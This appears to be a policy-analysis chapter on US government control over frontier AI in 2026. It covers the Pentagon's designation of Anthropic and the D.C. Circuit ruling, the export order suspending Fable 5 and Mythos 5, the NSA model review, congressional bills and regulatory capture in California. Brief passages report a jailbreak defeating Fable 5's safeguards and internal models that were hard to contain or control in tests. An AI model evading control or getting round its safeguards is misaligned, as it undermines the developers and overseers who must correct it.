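Lin ruled against Anthropic on one constitutional claim about the president's powers and stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force.

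### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The majority had signaled its view at the hearing in May, when Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. One example, which the government also cited in California, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given this example less weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

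The legal question was whether training a model to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it. The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic poses a risk even if its intentions are good, because it arranges how Claude works and Claude declines some tasks as a result.

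Anthropic had also argued that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the Pentagon needs new versions of AI systems and can't use ones "trapped in amber". He accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break", since the alternative was to examine every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic's lawyer had suggested that the Pentagon could stop buying from the company. That would not have removed the Claude models that reached the Pentagon through Palantir and other contractors, so the majority has the better argument on this point, at least for products used in the Pentagon's own systems.

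The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Michael's memo can support either court's ruling, because in it he complained about the terms, the publicity and the questions about the Venezuelan operation. The rulings conflict more over why the Pentagon acted than over what the statutes mean, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

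Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On her reading, the word does not cover an honest supplier enforcing restrictions it has openly stated. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

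The text partly supports both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others need no malice. But the majority's definitions would cover almost any software company, since all of them arrange how their products work and nearly all block some uses. That leaves the secretary's other findings, that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, as the only real limits on the power, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group whose members have an obvious interest in keeping control of their terms, opposes the ruling too.

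Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the Defense Production Act, also filed one. Only Thayer filed one for the government. The imbalance shows that few organised groups wanted to defend the designation in public, but the briefs for Anthropic did not persuade the majority.

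### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary and other agency heads "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress requires. The panel had called any such error harmless, because Anthropic got to respond in March and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June.

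The full court had not acted on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the court is willing to correct its own panels. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

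### The terms other developers accepted

Within hours of the February deadline, OpenAI announced a contract for classified work. The company says the contract lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but that OpenAI runs them in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and has staff with security clearances involved. The contract refers to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After public criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

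In an internal memo about this deal that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and some of the messaging about them "straight up lies". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight. But the terms do differ. If a contract forbids only what current law and policy forbid, the government can loosen it by changing the policy. Anthropic's exclusions did not depend on the law. However, OpenAI's filters can block a request if they work as described, whereas Anthropic could not enforce its exclusions on the Pentagon's networks.

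OpenAI's safety filters could also cause it trouble. A company that keeps control of such filters is setting up its product to decline some requests, which is how the D.C. Circuit's majority defined a supply-chain risk. OpenAI is protected because the Pentagon trusts it, but a later defence secretary may not.

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, followed by OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Hegseth's January order requires the lawful-use clause in all such contracts, and he told Amodei that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's objections. Their acceptance gave the Pentagon much better alternatives to Anthropic. If Google and OpenAI had insisted on the same two exclusions, Hegseth would have had to accept them or rely mainly on xAI for his most capable models.

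### How hard Claude was to replace

Trump wrote in February, "We don't need it, we don't want it", but he gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Michael's email of 4 March also suggests that at least one senior official still hoped to keep it. Contractors' trade associations told Lin's court about frozen partnerships and products that companies would have to re-engineer. Others switched quickly, including one of Anthropic's partners, which moved to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

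In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, even in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software it uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. The 180-day deadline had run out at the beginning of September, so the replacement took about as long as officials had planned. Officials have not disclosed what the replacement cost or whether the new models work as well.

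The NSA may be an exception. It is part of the Pentagon, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon's statement to the BBC covered it. According to news reports in April, more than a month after the designation, the NSA was deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The White House was also discussing Mythos with Amodei that month, and in late August Lin wrote that the government was still talking to Anthropic about using the model in sensitive work. The government did not explain to her why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. A likely reason is that several companies could provide a general assistant, but few or none could match Mythos.

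### The contract, the use and the precedent

Each side got part of what it wanted in the contract dispute. Hegseth never got Claude without restrictions. He did not use the Defense Production Act, and unlike Yahoo in 2008, Anthropic never faced a court order to provide its service. Anthropic kept its usage policy but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon did much better on its wider aim, since "any lawful use" is now the standard term for its other AI suppliers.

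The Pentagon prevailed almost completely on actual use. It can now use other frontier models for any purpose its lawyers consider lawful, subject to whatever safeguards the models' developers have kept. Anthropic's refusal prevented nothing if Parnell was right that the Pentagon never wanted the excluded uses. If he was wrong, the refusal may have delayed those uses by some months, until other models replaced Claude. By the counterfactual test, Anthropic had little influence over what the military does with AI, though the publicity may have helped OpenAI get its added wording on surveillance.

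The exclusions were also narrow while they lasted. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that doing so would not have broken the company's rules.

The Pentagon has the stronger precedent for now. Only the D.C. Circuit reviews exclusions under the 2018 law, so its reading applies to contractors nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but a company could cite it if officials announce a punishment on social media and look for a legal basis afterwards. Contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor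 Speech*. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, though Hegseth had no legal power to order them to do so.

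## Who controls the release of a frontier model

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over a model that the military was already using. The decision whether to release a model, and to whom, comes earlier, and until 2026 American developers mostly made it themselves. In June 2026 the federal government set up a voluntary review of new models, and ten days later it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models the company had just released.

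### The limited release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plan to offer it to the public, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to more than forty companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic had reportedly warned officials about the model in March, but no law required the company to hold it back, and the decision appears to have been its own.

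Anthropic also decided who could not use the model. Some European banks did not get access, and the French developer Mistral began building a model for them. A member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked for access, and Anthropic refused. The Chinese embassy denied that the request had anything to do with its government. Even the US Treasury reportedly had to seek access. Some security researchers suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but people without the model could do little to check this.

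The company's control was imperfect. A few members of a private chat group reportedly got into the model on the day of the announcement, using details from a data breach at another firm. The head start for defenders also achieved less than it might have. Anthropic said in May that its first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, the finders had disclosed only a tenth of them and developers had fixed fewer than one in a hundred.

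### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model for its own use instead of releasing it. Axios reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release the strongest models safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

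OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That seems right, since a model that is hard to control can damage the company's own network or reach other people's systems from there. Keeping the model internal also lets the company benefit from it, through faster research for example, while outsiders cannot test it.

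### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

Anthropic's caution over Mythos helped get the government involved. The model partly inspired an AI safety order that President Trump shelved in May, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

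The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the procedure, which is voluntary. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

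The order therefore lets officials examine a model but not block its release. The tests cover only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. And since the 30 days lead up to a planned release, a model that the developer keeps for itself may never be reviewed.

Waiting can be expensive for a developer if a model really does lose about 96% of its value in a year. At that rate, the share of its value that a developer loses by waiting t years is

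L = 1 − e^(−3.2t)

A 30-day wait would mean a loss of about 23%. The loss would be smaller if competitors also had to wait, or if the developer would have spent the month on its own tests anyway.

Officials had until 1 August to work out the details. Shortly before the deadline, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear what the review would involve or whether it was truly voluntary. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

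In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for the White House framework for testing AI models to be published. They objected that officials had previewed it to selected technology companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A small developer can't easily prepare for a review whose rules only its larger competitors have read. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

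In October, Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outsider can catch a mistake, because the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu wants federally funded research centres to assess the models and the government's standards institute to publish the criteria. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding how a hospital or a power company can qualify for early access.

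The administration has since added a second voluntary layer. On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), and six companies joined an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

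On 3 December, officials and company leaders set the first deadlines under this accord, which Political Wire describes as nonbinding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

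### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the first order. Fable 5 was for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards that passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a less capable model.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's export control letter at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. It then switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

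The order did not require a global shut-off, but Anthropic ran the models on a cloud service that all its customers shared. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls a global shut-off the path of least resistance. Checking every user's passport would not have been enough, because many people reach a model through other software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives the examples of internal tools and automated agents that send requests on employees' behalf (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). If an American bank's coding tool sent a request to Fable 5 for a programmer in New York with an Indian passport, Anthropic might see only the bank's account.

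The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that might let people use Fable 5 for hacking. The company said the flaws the jailbreak had uncovered were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

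The government has not published its evidence, but it had some reason for alarm. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, points out that Anthropic itself had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards. If officials thought those safeguards were failing, waiting for proof of damage could have meant acting too late. Anthropic's claim about other models is easier to check than the government's unpublished evidence, though the company had an obvious interest in making it.

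The order fitted the danger poorly in one respect, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign one and would have kept access. Officials were also worried about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a rule about foreigners makes more sense for them. But the order more likely targeted foreigners because export law, which applies to them, was the quickest power available.

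On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which suggests that officials cared more about who was using the model than about its safeguards. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew all the controls. According to his letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models".

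### Formal and practical power

The Commerce Department's order barred only foreigners from two models, but in effect it withdrew them from everyone, including Americans, whom the department had no clear power to cut off. The department's power over foreigners was also legally uncertain, and no court has settled the question because Anthropic complied and the order ended after 18 days.

Going to court would have made little commercial sense. By the depreciation formula, 18 days cost Anthropic about 15% of the models' value, and a four-month lawsuit with the models switched off would have cost about 66%. A judge might have suspended the order sooner, but a developer can't count on that. The government can therefore win a dispute over a release without the better legal argument if it acts quickly and the company is unwilling to break the order.

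By the counterfactual test, the order is one of the clearest cases of government influence over AI, because Anthropic almost certainly would not have withdrawn Fable 5 without it. The company had released the model three days earlier, defended its safeguards and objected publicly to the order. The order also had a much wider effect than the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, which did not affect most of the company's customers.

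Anthropic's promise about "future models" may matter more than the 18 days. Trump's order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory preclearance, but four weeks later Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on releases. The promise is vague, and Anthropic could dispute what it requires, but the company has a strong reason to interpret it broadly because the Commerce Department could send another letter.

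OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to, and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". His complaint suggests that OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model more widely. OpenAI had also recently seen what officials could do to a company that went ahead with a release. In April Anthropic had chosen the first users of Mythos itself, but by late June the government had a large say in who got the newest models from both companies.

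Government intervention before release may have become routine. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or the legal power that officials used, so it is unclear whether officials blocked the models or companies chose to follow their advice. The review is officially voluntary, but if he is right, it works much like a licensing requirement.

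The government can delay a model's release or narrow its audience, but nothing in these events shows that it can make a developer release a model, or that it would learn about a dangerous one if the developer didn't disclose it.

### The request to pause cryptography research

A dispute over research on unreleased models became public in December 2026. On 3 December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. The agency had reportedly made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further research limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

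VandeHei similarly writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

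Anthropic and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

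The statement did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That sounds like a polite argument against a pause, though the companies could still have agreed to a temporary one. The NSA has also disputed the reports, saying on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

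If the agency did ask for secrecy, it is hard to say how much difference the request made. The companies already had good reason to keep the findings secret, since their own systems rely on the same encryption and they do not expect to finish replacing it until the first half of 2027. The government also had no obvious way to compel them. A secrecy order for an invention begins with a patent application, and a company has little reason to patent a weakness in somebody else's encryption.

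The government learned of these weaknesses because the companies told it. It then had a say in when the public would find out, and it issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. People whose bank accounts and messages depend on this encryption had no part in either decision.

### A licence for driverless cars

California, by contrast, requires companies to get state permits before they run driverless cars on public roads, and it can restrict or suspend those permits. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, from freeways. It did so after several Waymo cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

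Waymo said nobody was hurt. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The state restricted Waymo anyway, because a good average safety record does not excuse a car that tries to drive past the police. Waymo then went further than the order required, as Anthropic had, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. But its taxis kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

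With a licence, the regulator could restrict only the activity that had gone wrong. The Commerce Department had no comparable rule for Fable 5, such as an order to turn off help with cybersecurity until Anthropic fixed the problem, so it sorted people by nationality. The public also knew what Waymo's cars had done, whereas officials did not make their evidence about Fable 5 public.

The comparison has limits. A car on a closed road is easy to see, but a developer may never notice that somebody has used its model to plan an attack. Regulators can count crashes per mile, but jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, whereas California could be sure that its order would keep the cars off its freeways. The permits gave the state a quick and lawful way to respond to these incidents, but did not prevent them.

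### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to let the federal government block dangerous AI models. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require evaluations of advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

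| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
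| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt |

MONITOR would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Developers would need approval before releasing a model, so an understaffed regulator could delay their releases. Under FRONTIER, a release would go ahead unless the government objected, so an understaffed regulator could let through a model that harms the public.

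The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the act would cover the kind of model that Axios described in November. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think the office could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

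An emergency power of this kind would have suited the government better in June than an export letter did. Officials could have openly halted Fable 5 for everyone, without a rule about nationality. Anthropic would have had the statutory process it asked for, though its fairness would depend on details such as how soon a developer could appeal and what evidence it could see. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

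Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. Its emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. By then, a model released on the day the act passed would have lost more than 99% of its value, at the rate used above. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Trump's June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, so unless he has changed his mind, a bill like MONITOR might need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto.

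## How far industry shapes the rules

By late 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft of a federal AI law alongside the three bills in Congress. A company that helps write a law can influence how AI is used for years without defying the government. If developers shaped the rules they now obey, governments have less influence than one would assume from their laws.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of this problem in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, or fixed prices. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which railways wanted to keep low. The limits tended to be higher where many farmers owned trucks and where railways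 carried goods over long distances and so competed less with trucks.

An industry can win a contest over a rule even when its opponents far outnumber it. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to one company and costs 250 million people a combined $100 million. Each person loses 40 cents, too little to justify spending an afternoon opposing the rule, while the company can afford a team of lobbyists to defend it.

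Industry influence over the rules is called regulatory capture, but writers disagree about how much the term covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a safety group that wins an amendment has captured the legislature. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An investigator has to say what the public interest required, show that the policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for that shift. Carpenter's standard is more useful here because it comes close to the counterfactual test.

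In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to learn when business gets its way. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians left it largely to company managers, who generally got the rules they wanted. Managers benefited mainly from their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise, and less from campaign donations. But voters were angry about executive pay, which gave politicians a reason to overrule managers on that issue. If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do best on technical details such as audit dates and reporting deadlines, and worst on disputes that get wide news coverage.

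### What the experts Wei interviewed said

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about which outcomes in American policy on general-purpose AI would count as regulatory capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried most about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals at the expense of others.

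| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials can find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious firms | 7 |
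| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The counts show how many experts thought of a channel, not how well it works. The sample of seventeen is small, and people who study AI policy may be quicker than others to see industry influence. The interviews were done before AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections. The study is a good guide to where to look for capture, but it can't show that any particular rule would have been different without the companies.

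In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger study with a similar limit, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common were contentious readings of existing law and attempts to shape how people talk about AI. The researchers worked from news articles about big international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Journalists write more often about companies pushing for something than about officials ignoring them, so this method probably finds more attempts than successes.

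### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is a better test because its legislature passed two bills on the same subject a year apart. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against "critical harms", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage.

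OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. They argued that it would slow innovation, discourage developers from publishing model weights, and intrude on a matter for Congress. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic at first asked for changes. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, removed criminal penalties for false statements to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm happened. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) calls this support tentative.

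Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated large, expensive models even when people used them for harmless things, but ignored smaller models that might be dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended transparency and ways to check developers' claims. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

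| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Same computing threshold, but the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write one, follow it and publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
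| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the training computation, and 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

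For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. The requirements that survived were mostly about disclosure. Those that could have stopped a release or made a developer pay for an outside check were dropped, including an audit requirement, starting in 2030, that Wiener had put in an earlier version of SB 53. One strength of SB 53 is that large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

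Anthropic got changes to the vetoed bill by offering qualified support. Opponents got the veto they had asked for, though they may not have caused it. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments in place of its own rules, and SB 53 lets the state accept federal standards for incident reports if they are equivalent.

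How much the lobbying changed Newsom's mind is uncertain. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills around the time of the veto, so he was not against regulating the industry in general. His objection to regulating models by size was serious, and some academics shared it. But he also noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests that structural power may have counted as well as lobbying. SB 53, which he accepted, uses the same computing threshold he had criticised. It differs from the vetoed bill in what it requires of developers above that threshold, which is also what the companies cared about most.

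SB 53 adds little to what the leading developers were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety plans before it passed, and Anthropic said the bill would formalise existing practice. But the law now requires developers to publish a plan and follow it. A developer can still weaken its plan, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

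The two bills fit Culpepper's theory only partly. SB 1047 got national attention, which under the theory should have hurt the companies, and they still won. But few voters were likely to choose a governor based on the bill, and a veto needs only one official. The removal of the audit requirement in 2025 fits the theory better, since hardly anyone outside the field was following the drafts.

### Federal limits on state laws

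The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main American rules written for the industry are state laws like SB 53. Congress can pre-empt these by passing a federal law that overrides them. Several large companies and investors asked for this in 2025, arguing that they could not comply with fifty different sets of rules. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

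The vote exaggerates how many senators opposed pre-emption. Supporters had tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years, and when that deal collapsed, even the ban's chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. But the vote was still a real defeat for the industry, because it had wanted the ban and the president's party controlled both houses. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that House leaders tried again in November. NOTUS attributes the failure of both attempts to opposition from both parties.

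President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, and put some of the federal broadband money for states with those laws at risk.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but an agency can make federal law only if Congress has given it the authority. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's AI law has become the test case in court (Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*). The order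 may still discourage legislators in states that need the broadband money from introducing bills, and court records would not show that effect.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, outside auditors would have examined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California had dropped this kind of check. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

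By December, all three main bills in Congress, including Trahan's, would have left stronger state laws in force. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses, but describes a federal standard as possible. After about eighteen months, the companies seeking pre-emption of state laws had an executive order of limited legal force but no statute.

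### AI money in the 2026 midterms

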